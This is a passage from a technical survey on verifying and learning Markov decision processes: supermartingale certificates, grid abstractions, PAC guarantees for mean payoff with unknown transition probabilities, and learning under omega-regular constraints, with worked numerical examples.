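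Some true requirements therefore have no Streett supermartingale. The null recurrent queue, in which the agent tosses a fair coin between weak and slow service, becomes empty infinitely often, but the fraction of time it spends empty is 0. A Streett supermartingale would prove that this fraction is positive, so none can exist. Kura and Unno (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, constructed stronger kinds of certificate. The most powerful kind takes probability distributions as values instead of numbers, and one exists for every Markov chain that satisfies an omega-regular specification with probability 1. Their algorithm searches for the second most powerful kind. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) gives rules with a similar guarantee for countable state spaces. When the specification holds with a probability below 1, these rules can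 prove a lower bound as close to that probability as desired. Both papers show that certificates exist, but finding one can still be hard.

### Probabilities below one

Few real systems meet a requirement with probability 1. In 2025, two groups extended the method to lower probabilities. Both first find a region that the system probably never leaves, then prove that runs staying inside it meet the requirement.

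*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) describes the region by a second function V₀ ≥ 0, which must not rise on average inside the region and must be at least 1 outside it. The probability of ever leaving the region is then at most the value of V₀ at the start.

The main example from Abate and colleagues is a gambler who wins one unit with probability 0.51 and loses one with probability 0.49 until nothing is left. A gambler who starts with 10 units goes bankrupt with probability (49/51)¹⁰, or about 0.6703. No certificate can prove this on the whole state space, because in about a third of runs the gambler's money grows without bound. So they restrict the proof to states where the gambler has fewer than y units. In this region, the function y − x, where x is the gambler's current number of units, falls by 0.02 per step on average, which proves that a gambler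 who never reaches y eventually goes bankrupt. For V₀, they use the probability of reaching y before zero. This gives a lower bound of 0.62 on the probability of bankruptcy with y = 50, and 0.6702 with y = 200.

They also prove that a suitable region exists for any desired precision, provided the requirement is prefix-independent. An omega-regular specification may not be prefix-independent, but it becomes so once the automaton records the relevant part of the past. This proof does not guarantee a certificate for the runs inside the region, so completeness depends on the rule used to certify those runs.

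Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, use a safety function that starts at or below some η < 0 and falls by at least ε per step on average. Each change must also lie within a range of width M. The probability that the function ever reaches zero is then at most

exp(8ηε/M²).

Their example is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and moves by a uniformly random amount between −2 and 1 in each step. If it ever exceeds 100, it stops there permanently. The walk is required to visit the numbers at or below zero infinitely often. The safety function −9 + (5/16)x starts below −8, falls by 5/32 per step on average, and changes in each step by an amount within a range of width 1. The probability that the walk exceeds 100 is therefore at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. A second function proves that all other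 runs meet the requirement, so the walk meets it with a probability of at least 0.9999.

Henzinger and colleagues state that their certificates are incomplete, so a search for one may fail even if the system meets the requirement. A user whose search fails therefore can't tell whether to change the controller or the form of the certificate.

### How to find a certificate

The usual approach is to fix a template with unknown coefficients. For the mean length of the queue under fast service, take V(x) = ax² + bx. The drift inequality must hold for infinitely many lengths, but for x ≥ 1 it reads

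(1 − 0.4a)x + 0.6a − 0.2b ≤ g.

A linear function of x is at most g for all x ≥ 1 exactly when its slope is not positive and its value at x = 1 is at most g. Together with the condition for the empty queue, this gives three conditions: a ≥ 2.5, 1 + 0.2a − 0.2b ≤ g and 0.2a + 0.2b ≤ g. Adding the last two gives 2g ≥ 1 + 0.4a ≥ 2, so g is at least 1. Choosing a = b = 2.5 attains g = 1. A linear-programming solver would find this certificate immediately, even though the queue has infinitely many states.

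With more variables, Farkas' lemma serves the same purpose. It replaces the claim that one linear inequality follows from others at every point with the condition that finitely many suitable multipliers exist. Polynomial templates need related theorems. If the program must also find a controller or a supporting invariant, the conditions contain products of unknowns, so a linear program is no longer enough. The conditions then go to Z3 or a similar solver for logical formulas over real numbers.

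In one test, Abate and colleagues (2024) used a program to design a heating controller for a room when the temperature outside was 280 K. The room temperature had to settle between 292 and 298 K despite random fluctuations. The program found the controller, the certificate and the invariant in about four seconds. A harder requirement, which included a permanent limit of 310 K, took 28.6 seconds. When the researchers built the limit into the controller and supplied the invariant themselves, the time fell to 4.6 seconds.

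| Source | What the certificate proves | Test systems | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abate and colleagues, 2024 | Probability 1 | 11 tasks, including random walks and room temperature | 0.09 to 29 s |
| Abate and colleagues, 2025 | Lower and upper bounds on the probability | 15 tasks on random walks and similar small models | 0.7 to 88 s |
| Henzinger and colleagues | A lower bound on the probability | 11 tasks on one-dimensional random walks | 0.35 to 172 s |

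These systems are tiny by engineering standards. The precision also depends on the template. For the gambler, quadratic functions took under 9 seconds to bound the probability of bankruptcy between 0.380 and 0.671. Polynomials of degree 5 took 88 seconds but narrowed the interval to between 0.621 and 0.671.

Neural networks can represent more complicated certificates. A typical method trains a network on sampled states and then uses a separate program to check the conditions everywhere. In a bounded continuous space, the program can do this by checking finitely many points. If the expected decrease can change by at most K per unit of distance, a decrease of ε + Kδ at one point guarantees a decrease of at least ε at all points within distance δ. The number of points needed grows quickly with the dimension, and it also grows with K, which is large if the network is steep.

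### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already computes value functions, which are functions of the state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with suitable rewards, the value function of a policy that meets an omega-regular specification with probability 1 can provide a Streett supermartingale.

The simplest case is to visit a target set T again and again. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in T and 0 otherwise, with discount factor γ. Outside T, the value U(s) of a state equals γ times the expected value of the next state. The expected value must therefore rise from one step to the next until the system reaches T. Since no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), the function

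W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − U(s)

is never negative and falls outside T, as a certificate should.

W must also fall by at least some fixed ε. To guarantee this, the theorem assumes that the expected time to reach T is at most some number H from every state in the invariant, which makes the decrease at least (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹. The queue violates this assumption because, under fast service, a line of x jobs takes 5x steps on average to empty, and this time has no upper limit as x grows. The method fails there because W never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), and a bounded function can't keep falling by a fixed amount for an arbitrarily long time. However, the function V(x) = x is a valid certificate for the same requirement.

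For general Streett pairs, the first reward design also rewards states from which the system will never visit A or B again. Abate and colleagues consider it generally unrealistic to compute these states. Their second design avoids computing them by giving a positive reward in B and a negative one in the rest of A, and by discounting only in A and B. It assumes that the expected number of steps in A before the next visit to B has a common upper bound for all starting states, and that the positive reward is large enough relative to the negative one.

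The experiments used a 20 × 20 grid with slippery movement and eight specifications. For each, the researchers took one policy that met the specification with probability 1 and one that did not. They calculated the value functions exactly, and the resulting certificates passed the check for all eight good policies and failed for all eight bad ones. PRISM confirmed the results. This supports the theorem, but a finite grid doesn't need certificates, since PRISM can analyse it directly.

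A harder test would be a continuous system in which a neural network only approximates the value function, which Abate and colleagues leave for future work. They report that researchers have learned neural certificates for termination, reachability, stability and reaching a target while avoiding danger, but that no data-driven method exists yet for omega-regular specifications in general. Any function that passes the check is a valid certificate, however it was found, so using an approximation does not make the guarantee less reliable. However, the approximation may fail the check and leave the user without a proof.

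### A certificate for mean payoff itself

No supermartingale certificate designed for mean payoff seems to have been published. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* comes closest. Its method applies to all prefix-independent requirements, and Abate and colleagues explicitly include limits of costs and rewards among these. But in the body of the paper they work out rules only for termination and omega-regular specifications.

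The missing rule is easy to derive if V changes by at most a constant K per step inside the region where the drift inequality holds. Over n steps, the total cost of a run that stays in the region is at most V(X₀) + ng plus the sum of the random deviations of V from its expected values. These deviations are bounded and have mean zero, so their average tends to zero with probability 1. Almost every run that never leaves the region therefore has a long-run average cost of at most g. If a function V₀ bounds the probability of leaving by V₀(X₀), the long-run average cost is at most g with probability at least 1 − V₀(X₀).

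For the queue under fast service, let the cost be 1 whenever jobs are waiting. The function V(x) = 2.5x changes by at most 2.5 per step and satisfies the inequality with g = 1/2, so on almost every run the server is busy at most half the time. For the mean queue length, V is quadratic and its changes are unbounded, so this simple version of the rule does not apply.

A learned function could also serve as V in the drift bound for expected averages. For any V ≥ 0, the smallest valid g is the largest value of

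c(x) + E[V(next)] − V(x)

over all states, so an imperfect V gives a looser bound rather than a wrong one. In an infinite state space, however, this largest value may be infinite. Suppose an agent has learned the bias of the queue under fast service up to a factor k, so that V(x) = 2.5k(x² + x). The expression then equals k + (1 − k)x. If the agent overestimates by 4%, the bound is 1.04. If it underestimates by 4%, the expression grows without limit and there is no bound at all. Accuracy on the states that the agent visits is therefore not enough, and V must also grow fast enough on states that it has hardly ever seen.

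### Grids for continuous states

Finite abstraction is the main alternative to certificates. It divides a continuous state space into cells and treats each cell as one state of a finite MDP, which a model checker can analyse. A simple method is to pick a representative point in each cell and use its transition probabilities for the entire cell.

The error depends on how much these probabilities vary within a cell. Suppose that moving the current state by a distance d changes the probability density of the next state by at most Hd at any point. In a cell of diameter δ, the density is then wrong by at most Hδ. If the state space has length, area or volume L, the probability of any event after one step is wrong by at most

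e = HδL.

For a run of T steps, we can replace the true steps with grid steps one at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of an event by at most e, so the total error is at most THδL.

Lavaei and colleagues used a bound of this kind in *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their agent learns on the grid without an explicitly constructed finite model. The system has to meet its requirements within a fixed number of steps, so T is finite and a fine enough grid makes the error as small as desired.

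For a vehicle on a track 10 metres long with H = 0.2, cells of one millimetre give an error of up to 0.002 per step. The bound on the total error is 0.1 after 50 steps, but it reaches 1 after 500 steps and is then useless. Reducing the bound to 0.01 for 1,000 steps takes two million cells, and many more if the state also includes speed, while no cell size is small enough for an infinite run.

Tiny errors per step can completely change a long-run average, so this limitation is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose a robot patrols near a stairwell and never falls, but the grid gives it a one-in-a-million chance of falling in each step. In the grid model, it eventually falls with probability 1, and the average 0/1 failure cost is 1 instead of 0. Reducing the chance to one in a billion only delays the fall. The opposite error is more dangerous, since a grid that rounds a small risk down to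 zero makes an unsafe robot look safe.

The error stays bounded if the system forgets its past quickly enough. Measure the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Suppose that, under a given stationary policy, the next-state distributions from any two states are at most 1 − β apart, for some β > 0. Let D be the distance between the stationary distributions of the true model and the grid model. One true step shrinks this distance to at most (1 − β)D, and replacing the true step by a grid step adds at most e. Since both distributions are stationary, D ≤ (1 − β)D + e, and hence

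D ≤ e/β.

With e = 0.002 and β = 0.1, the long-run average of any cost between 0 and 1 is wrong by at most 0.02. The robot by the stairwell violates the condition, because a fallen robot and a patrolling one never have a next state in common.

Unbounded systems violate this condition too. A queue with 100 jobs and an empty one can't reach the same length within a few steps, and for any fixed number of steps, some pairs of queues start too far apart to do so. The grid bound has a similar problem because L is infinite. An unbounded continuous system therefore first needs a drift condition to limit the time it spends far from the centre. One can then truncate the model and apply a grid to the part that remains. The truncation and grid errors add up, and the effect of the starting state must still fade fast enough within the remaining part.

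## What can be guaranteed when the transition probabilities must be learned?

Certificates, grids and model checkers require known transition probabilities. An engineer with only a simulator must estimate these probabilities from samples, so the best possible result is a PAC guarantee. For the mean payoff, even a PAC guarantee requires an assumption that more data cannot replace.

### What samples can't show

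In one model of the robot that patrols near a stairwell, the robot never falls. In a second model, it falls with a probability of one in a billion per step, so the average failure cost is 1 instead of 0, as in the grid example. But with a probability of 99.9%, a million samples from the second model contain no fall and look just like samples from the first. An algorithm that reliably answers 0 for the first model will therefore almost always answer 0 for the second. Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem, because there is always another model with a risk so small that it probably won't show up in them.

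Over a fixed horizon of 1,000 steps, the probability of a fall differs by only about one in a million between the two models, so confusing them does little harm. The same problem arises in other systems. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, a confidence interval can't prove that a transition is absent, even if an action has never produced it in many trials.

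The usual remedy is p_min, the known lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities. After n samples of an action, the probability that a particular successor exists but hasn't appeared is at most

(1 − p_min)ⁿ.

For p_min = 0.05 and an error probability of 0.0001, about 180 samples are enough.

Estimating a transition's probability takes much longer. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed frequency of an outcome over n samples exceeds its true probability by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). For ε = 0.01 and the same error probability of 1/10,000, this requires n = ln(10,000)/(2 · 0.01²), or about 46,000 samples. That is about 250 times as many as an algorithm needs to find out which transitions exist.

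Hoeffding's inequality gives overly wide confidence intervals for probabilities close to 0 or 1. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution. If an outcome never occurs in 917 samples, a one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval already puts its probability below 0.01.

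Agarwal and colleagues defend p_min as a light assumption compared with knowing every possible transition. This is fair for a protocol that tosses coins, since the designer can read p_min off the program. It is harder to determine p_min for physical faults. For the bit flip with probability 10⁻¹⁰ in the earlier flight example, ruling out an unseen successor would take about 92 billion samples per action. If an engineer wrongly assumes p_min = 0.05, sampling is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because the 180 samples required for that value miss a successor with probability 0.001 about 84% of the time.

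### Learning the whole model first

The simplest approach is to estimate every transition probability, compute the best mean payoff in the estimated model, and use a perturbation theorem to bound the error. Pérez (2021), in *Partially Known MDPs*, gives such a theorem for two MDPs that have the same possible transitions. Let |S| be the number of states, and let the rewards be known and lie between 0 and 1. If each transition probability in one model is within a factor of 1 + d of its counterpart in the other, and

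d ≤ ε/(4e^(2|S|)),

then the mean payoff of every stationary policy differs by at most ε between the models.

For ten states and ε = 0.01, d is about 5 × 10⁻¹². The engineer would have to know a transition probability of 0.05 to within about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³. With an error probability of 0.0001, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 7 × 10²⁵ samples of a single action. Collecting them would take two billion years at a billion samples per second.

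The exponential comes from the last step of the proof, where Pérez replaces the error bound (1 + d)^(2|S|) − 1, which is about 2|S|d when d is small, with the much larger e^(2|S|) · d. The smaller bound follows from the fact that, for a fixed policy, the discounted time spent in a state is a quotient of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, each of degree at most |S| with nonnegative coefficients. Changing each probability by a factor of at most 1 + d changes each polynomial by a factor of at most (1 + d)^|S|, and the quotient by at most (1 + d)^(2|S|). Letting the discount factor approach 1 extends this to the mean payoff.

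Without that replacement, d ≈ 0.0005 is enough for ten states, and the requirement falls to about 7 billion samples per action, which is still far too many for a model that small. The requirement grows with the square of the number of states instead of exponentially.

Agarwal and colleagues also object to the approach itself, which requires the same precision for every transition, even those that hardly affect the mean payoff. The theorem uses only the largest error, even if some estimates are more precise than necessary. A user who stops the computation early gets no result.

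A similar exponential appears in the simpler problem of deciding whether an agent can reach a target with probability 1. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) requires a model accuracy of (p_min/2)^D/(2D), where D is the largest finite distance to the target. With p_min = 0.05 and D = 10, this is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. The paper leaves open whether the exponential dependence on D is necessary, but its experiments suggest the bound is loose in practice.

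### Learning only what matters

The algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues calculates the error from the actual confidence intervals instead of from a general theorem. It combines the on-demand value iteration described earlier with a method for learning reachability probabilities. The user supplies ε, δ, p_min and a simulator, but doesn't have to know the number of states. An earlier PAC method for infinite-horizon properties required the number of states, the system's mixing time and a simulator that could start in any state.

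Each simulated run begins in the initial state. In a new state the agent picks an action at random, and on later visits it picks the action with the highest upper bound, as in on-demand value iteration.

To keep the total error probability below δ, the algorithm divides it among the transitions. An action has at most 1/p_min successors, so each transition receives

η = δ · p_min / (number of state-action pairs found so far).

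With δ = 0.1, p_min = 0.05 and 1,000 pairs, η is 0.000005, twenty times smaller than the 0.0001 used above. The two sample counts rise by only about a third, to 238 and 61,000, because they depend on the logarithm of η. Whenever the algorithm discovers new pairs, η shrinks and all the intervals widen slightly.

If a run keeps returning to the same state, the algorithm looks for an end component among the states it has visited. It accepts a set of states and actions once it has sampled every action in the set at least ln η/ln(1 − p_min) times without leaving the set. The set is only probably an end component, so the algorithm adds the stay action to each state in it and uses deflation instead of collapsing the states. If runs often end in a component that seems to have a high value, the algorithm collects more samples there, five times as many in each new round.

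The value updates must also allow for errors in the estimates. From each observed frequency, the algorithm subtracts a margin of √(ln(1/η)/(2n)), which leaves some probability unassigned. In 1,000 samples, an action might lead to one state 600 times and to another 400 times. With η = 0.000005 the margin is 0.078, so the two states receive probabilities of 0.522 and 0.322, and 0.156 remains. If the states are worth 0.5 and 0.7, the action's bounds depend on where this remainder goes:

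| Update | Value of the unassigned part | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 0 for the lower bound, 1 for the upper | 0.486 | 0.643 |
| Grey-box | Worst or best successor seen so far | 0.564 | 0.596 |

The grey-box update is valid only if the algorithm has seen all successors. Agarwal and colleagues use it inside probable end components, where the sampling test makes it unlikely that a successor has been missed, and use the black-box update elsewhere. The black-box update has a wider margin, which applies to every step on the way to a component, so long paths lead to wide intervals.

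The earlier machine that breaks with probability 0.2 and is repaired with probability 0.5 shows how the interval shrinks within a component. With δ = 0.1 and p_min = 0.2, η is 0.01, and 21 samples per state are enough to accept the two states as an end component. After 1,000 samples per state, if the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities, the mean payoff lies between 0.646 and 0.783. Narrowing this interval to a width of 0.02 takes about 47,000 samples per state.

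The algorithm stops when the interval at the initial state is narrow enough. It is an anytime algorithm, so a user who interrupts it early gets the midpoint of the current interval and its half-width, with the same nominal confidence.

### How far the proof reaches

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the interval is PAC when the algorithm stops, but they don't bound the running time. No useful bound could hold in general for an algorithm that has to start every run in the initial state. For example, an agent might have to pass ten stages in a row, each of which succeeds with probability 0.05 and otherwise sends it back to the start. Passing all ten takes about 10¹³ steps on average. If the value beyond the last stage could be either 0 or 1, no algorithm can give a useful interval until a run gets there.

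The stated confidence also needs three corrections. The proof allows a probability of δ for wrong estimates and another δ for missed successors in end components, so the total error probability can reach 2δ. Halving both allowances fixes this with little overhead. In the 2022 pseudocode, value iteration returns the largest increase for both bounds, but a valid lower bound requires the smallest. The algorithm also rescales rewards by the highest reward observed so far, so the upper bound can be too low if an unexplored state has a higher one. Rescaling by a known maximum supplied by the user avoids this.

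Budde and colleagues warn that a tool can lose its guarantee if it recalculates an interval after every sample and stops once the interval is narrow enough, because the estimate and the width of the interval are generally correlated. This objection doesn't apply to a single probability, where Hoeffding's margin depends only on the number of samples. But the width of the mean-payoff interval also depends on the estimates, and so does the algorithm's stopping time. The proof by Agarwal and colleagues treats the number of samples as fixed in advance.

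One can make the margins valid at all times by allowing an error probability of only η/(n(n + 1)) after the n-th sample, because these probabilities add up to η over all n. For a margin of 0.01 and η = 0.0001, this raises the number of samples required from about 46,000 to about 166,000. Confidence sequences are intervals that hold at all times simultaneously, and *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) is about their use in this setting.

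### Random waiting times

Agarwal and colleagues extend the algorithm to continuous-time MDPs, in which the system stays in each state for a random, exponentially distributed time. The mean payoff is then the average reward per unit of time, so the algorithm must also estimate the average stay in each state. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply because these times have no upper limit, but a related bound gives the number of samples needed for a given relative error. For a relative error of 3% and an error probability of 0.0001, about 23,000 samples are enough, however long the average stay is.

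If every average stay is correct to within 3%, the mean payoff is off by at most about 6% of the highest reward rate. The algorithm gets a tighter upper bound by assuming the longest plausible stays in states that earn more than the average and the shortest in all others. It does the reverse for the lower bound.

### The experiments

In the journal version of August 2025, Agarwal and colleagues call their algorithm the first practical one for this problem. Their experiments, as reported in 2022, used 15 discrete-time and 10 continuous-time models, with ε = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and a limit of 30 minutes. With black-box updates, the interval was narrower than 0.1 for 9 of the 15 discrete-time models. Most of the 15 runs reached the time limit, and the clearest successes were three models with five to eight states.

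They also tried a faster variant that uses grey-box updates everywhere, even when the algorithm may have missed some successors. The last column below gives their estimate of how much this adds to the error probability of 0.1.

| Model | States | True value | Black-box updates | Grey-box updates | Time with grey-box updates | Added error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf | 3,001,911 | 1 | 0.923 to 1 | 0.990 to 1 | 116 s | 0.39 |
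| Computer virus | 809 | 0 | 0 to 0.532 | 0 to 0.008 | 273 s | 0.000003 |
| Client-server protocol | 184 | 0.333 | 0.328 to 0.362 | 0.332 to 0.337 | 127 s | 0.75 |
| Wireless network | 2,954 | 1 | 0.658 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 17 s | 0.29 |
| Self-stabilising protocol | 1,023 | 1 | 0.363 to 1 | 0.999 to 1 | 27 s | 0.009 |
| Pac-Man | 498 | 0.551 | 0.536 to 0.575 | 0.548 to 0.558 | 215 s | 0.007 |

With black-box updates, the algorithm explored only 487 of the roughly 3 million states in Zeroconf. This is a favourable case because the optimal value is 1, the highest possible, so the upper bound is correct from the start. The algorithm only has to find a few good components to raise the lower bound.

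The virus model, by contrast, is a single end component with a best mean payoff of 0, and the algorithm has to lower the upper bound by sampling more than 800 states. After half an hour, it had only narrowed the best mean payoff to between 0 and 0.53. For a model of blackjack, where the best mean payoff is also 0, the final interval was 0 to 0.30.

If the reward is 1 in failed states, a low upper bound shows that no policy fails often, including any a learner might try. To find such a bound, the algorithm has to rule out every route to failure, as in the virus model. If the reward is 1 in safe states, a high lower bound shows only that some safe policy exists, and the algorithm may find one quickly, as in Zeroconf.

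The continuous-time results were weaker. With black-box updates, four of the ten intervals were less than 0.1 wide. For a job-scheduling model with 7,393 states, the interval was still 0.02 to 1 after 30 minutes. With grey-box updates, that interval narrowed to between 0.936 and 1, and seven of the ten models reached the required precision in time.

### What the faster updates cost

With grey-box updates, all 15 discrete-time models reached the required precision within eleven minutes. However, the total error probability rises from 0.1 to as much as 0.85 for the client-server protocol, which leaves a guaranteed confidence of only 15%, and to 0.49 for Zeroconf. Agarwal and colleagues describe the loss of confidence as small, but their own figures show a large loss for several models. The reported intervals were still close to the true values, so the variant may be a good heuristic, but it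 provides almost no guarantee for these models.

Even these figures may be too low, because they weight each possible omission by the probability of reaching the state where it would occur. In the self-stabilising protocol, the algorithm visited some states only once or twice. If it has sampled an action with two possible successors only once, it has missed one of them. Runs seldom reach such states, so the weighting makes the added error probability small, and the figure reflects how much an omission is likely to matter rather than how likely it is.

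One could avoid this loss by using grey-box updates only for actions that have passed the sampling test for end components, which requires 238 samples in the example with 1,000 state-action pairs. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes another test, which adds up the lower confidence bounds of all observed successors. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, which is too small for another successor. For an action with one observed successor and an exact one-sided interval, both tests require the same number of samples. With several successors, the second test usually requires more, but it uses only intervals that the algorithm already has.

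A user who knows how many successors each action has can get both speed and confidence. In this true grey-box setting, the algorithm can use the faster update for an action as soon as it has seen every successor. All 15 models then reached the required precision in under nine minutes. For many engineered systems, the number of successors is easier to find out than the probabilities, since a designer often knows an action's possible outcomes but not how likely each one is.

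### Learning without a model

All these methods store estimates for individual transitions. Budde and colleagues point out that the memory needed to learn a model this way grows with the square of the number of states, whereas ordinary statistical model checking, which only averages over simulated runs, needs constant memory. Model-free algorithms are a compromise, storing a fixed number of values for each state-action pair, however many successors it has.

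Brázdil and colleagues present a model-free algorithm that gives PAC lower and upper bounds on the maximum probability of reaching a target. They describe its main contribution as a proof that such a result is possible. The algorithm updates an action's value only after collecting many samples of its successors, so that their average is probably accurate. If a run stays in a region for long enough, the algorithm assumes it has probably entered an end component.

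Ruling out an exit from a region can take a very long time. Suppose a policy keeps the agent in a region of ten states that may have an exit, with p_min = 0.05. If the exit exists, the simplest argument shows only that the agent leaves within ten steps with a probability of at least 0.05¹⁰. Ruling out an exit from this bound with an error probability of 0.0001 takes about 10¹⁵ steps. An algorithm that counts the samples of each action needs only about 180 samples per action, once it can reach the states concerned.

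### Sharing data between transitions

Recent work improves several parts of this approach, though mostly for objectives other than mean payoff. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses the fact that the same unknown quantity often affects many transitions. If two transitions have the same probability, the method can pool their samples. If a known formula relates their probabilities, estimates of one limit the possible values of the other.

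In their example, a Mars rover communicates through two satellites with unknown reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. The probability of successful communication at each position is a known combination of the two. Suppose it is 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ at position A and 0.9θ₁ + 0.1θ₂ at position B, and that samples put the probability at A between 0.78 and 0.82 and the probability at B between 0.86 and 0.90. At position C the probability is 0.1θ₁ + 0.9θ₂, which equals twice the probability at A minus the probability at B, so it must lie between 0.66 and 0.78 even if the rover has never been there. If each position were estimated separately, the probability at an unvisited C could be anything between 0 and 1.

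Schnitzer and colleagues then look for a policy that does well for all parameter values consistent with the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's value in the true system is at least its worst value over this set. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard in general, so they enlarge the set to one that is easier to handle, which weakens the guarantee but keeps it valid. The method still requires structural knowledge. For more general temporal requirements, it matters which transitions are possible, and Schnitzer and colleagues note that existing methods often assume the possible successors are known.

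### Why the algorithm fails for infinite models

Agarwal and colleagues don't require the user to know the number of states, but they assume it is finite. The queue without a cap shows why they need this assumption. It has a positive p_min, but no finite set of queue lengths is closed. Unless the samples contain no arrivals at some length, the algorithm never finds a probable end component and so has no stay action to take. A run ends only after a stay action, so the first run never ends. A user who interrupts it gets the initial interval from 0 to 1.

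This problem remains even if the rewards are bounded, such as a reward of 1 whenever more than ten jobs are waiting. If the cost is the length of the line, the algorithm also can't rescale the costs to between 0 and 1, and a few unseen states may dominate the average. Budde and colleagues state that no PAC method exists for estimating the mean of an unknown distribution with unbounded support. For example, a cost of 10¹² that occurs with probability 10⁻⁹ adds 1,000 to the mean, but a million samples will probably not contain it.

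Perturbation bounds fail too. With arrival probability 0.2 and service probability 0.201, the mean length of the line is 200. If the service probability is 0.199, the line grows forever. The two models have the same possible transitions, and their service probabilities differ by only 1%, but only the first has a finite mean payoff. This doesn't contradict the theorem for finite models, because that theorem's error bound grows with the number of states.

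A guarantee is still possible with more knowledge of the model. Suppose the operator uses constant slow service and knows that the arrival and service probabilities are the same at every length, as long as jobs are waiting. Samples from all lengths then provide information on just two numbers. About 46,000 samples for each are enough to estimate both to within 0.01. If the estimates are 0.2 and 0.3, the formula p/(q − p) puts the mean length between

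0.19/(0.31 − 0.19) ≈ 1.58 and 0.21/(0.29 − 0.21) ≈ 2.63.

Each of the four confidence limits is wrong with probability at most 0.0001, so the interval contains the true mean with probability at least 0.9996. For models without such a formula, the operator could look for a drift condition that holds for all parameter values consistent with the data.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that long lines behave like short ones. Under slow service, the line holds more than 40 jobs only about 6 times in 100 million steps, so 46,000 samples will almost certainly contain no such line. If the server slowed down permanently at that length, the samples would look the same, but the line could grow forever. For an infinite model, the operator therefore has to know something beyond p_min about the states that the samples don't cover.

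## Can an agent keep hard requirements while it learns to maximise mean payoff?

The algorithms in the previous section can restart their simulator whenever a run goes badly. A robot that learns while it operates has only one run, which includes its mistakes. If the engineer knows which transitions are possible, the robot can still meet some requirements from its first step. Without this knowledge, it may be able to meet them only eventually or on average.

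### What the agent must know

Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018), in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, study an agent in a finite MDP with unknown transition probabilities and rewards. The agent knows which transitions are possible and a lower bound p_min on their probabilities, and it learns the rewards as it receives them.

The requirement is a parity objective. Every state has a whole number called its priority, and a run meets the requirement if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For example, if the charger has priority 0 and all other states have priority 1, the robot must keep returning to the charger. A robot that has fallen down the stairs can't return, so the same priorities also forbid a fall. Any omega-regular specification can be expressed as a parity objective if each state of the decision process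 also records the current state of an automaton that reads the run.

Before learning starts, an algorithm removes all states from which no policy can enforce the requirement, along with every action that might lead to them. It only needs to know which transitions are possible. Throughout learning, the robot therefore never takes an action that could end in a fall, even when it explores at random. The other part of the requirement, returning to the charger, does not limit how long the robot may stay away.

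### Two achievable combinations

The requirement can hold with probability 1 or on every possible run. The stricter version also covers runs of probability zero, such as one in which a fair coin lands heads forever. For an MDP that is a single end component, Křetínský and colleagues prove that the agent can achieve either of these combinations:

| Requirement holds | Memory | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|
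| With probability 1 | Finite | Within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| On every run | Infinite | Within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ |

"The best" means the highest payoff among policies that satisfy the same version of the requirement, so it can be lower in the second row.

One of their examples illustrates the finite-memory policy. An agent repeatedly chooses between actions a and b, and only a can lead to a state that the agent must visit infinitely often. Which action earns more depends on unknown probabilities. The agent tries both actions many times, and if b looks better, it then repeats a cycle of choosing b K times and a once. A large K keeps the loss small, and because the agent never stops returning to a, it visits the required state infinitely often with probability 1.

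In general, the agent first explores at random and estimates the model. It then moves to the most profitable part of the component in which the lowest priority is even. There it alternates forever between following the best policy for its estimates for many steps and taking a short random walk, which has a positive probability of visiting the required state.

A random walk could in principle miss the required state forever, so a guarantee for every run also needs a fallback. Suppose each attempt at a profitable action visits the required state with probability at least 0.05, while a less profitable action is certain to visit it. The agent uses the profitable action in rounds. If a round passes without a visit, it switches permanently to the certain action. Every run then meets the requirement. If the rounds consist of 194, 195, 196, … attempts, the probability that the agent ever switches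 is at most

0.95¹⁹⁴ + 0.95¹⁹⁵ + 0.95¹⁹⁶ + … = 20 · 0.95¹⁹⁴,

or about 0.1%. If all rounds had the same length and a round could fail, the agent would eventually switch with probability 1. It needs infinite memory because it has to count the attempts in ever longer rounds. The general policy also switches to its fallback if it finds that its estimates have missed a known transition, or if it fails to reach the chosen part of the component in time.

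The agent can calculate in advance how long to explore, but the time is impractically long. The proof requires every estimated transition probability to be within εp_min/(24|S|) of the true value, where |S| is the number of states. For ten states, ε = 0.01 and p_min = 0.05, this tolerance is about 0.000002. With an error probability of 0.0001, Hoeffding's inequality then requires about a trillion samples of each action. The bound on the exploration time is also exponential in the number of states, since an agent that can't restart has to travel to the states it needs to sample.

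### Why the agent can't do better

Křetínský and colleagues give an example in which no stronger combination is possible. It amounts to two rooms joined by a corridor that the agent must eventually stop using. The agent can compare the rooms for any finite time, but it must then commit to one based on finitely many samples, which are misleading with positive probability. No policy can therefore guarantee a payoff within ε of the best with probability 1.

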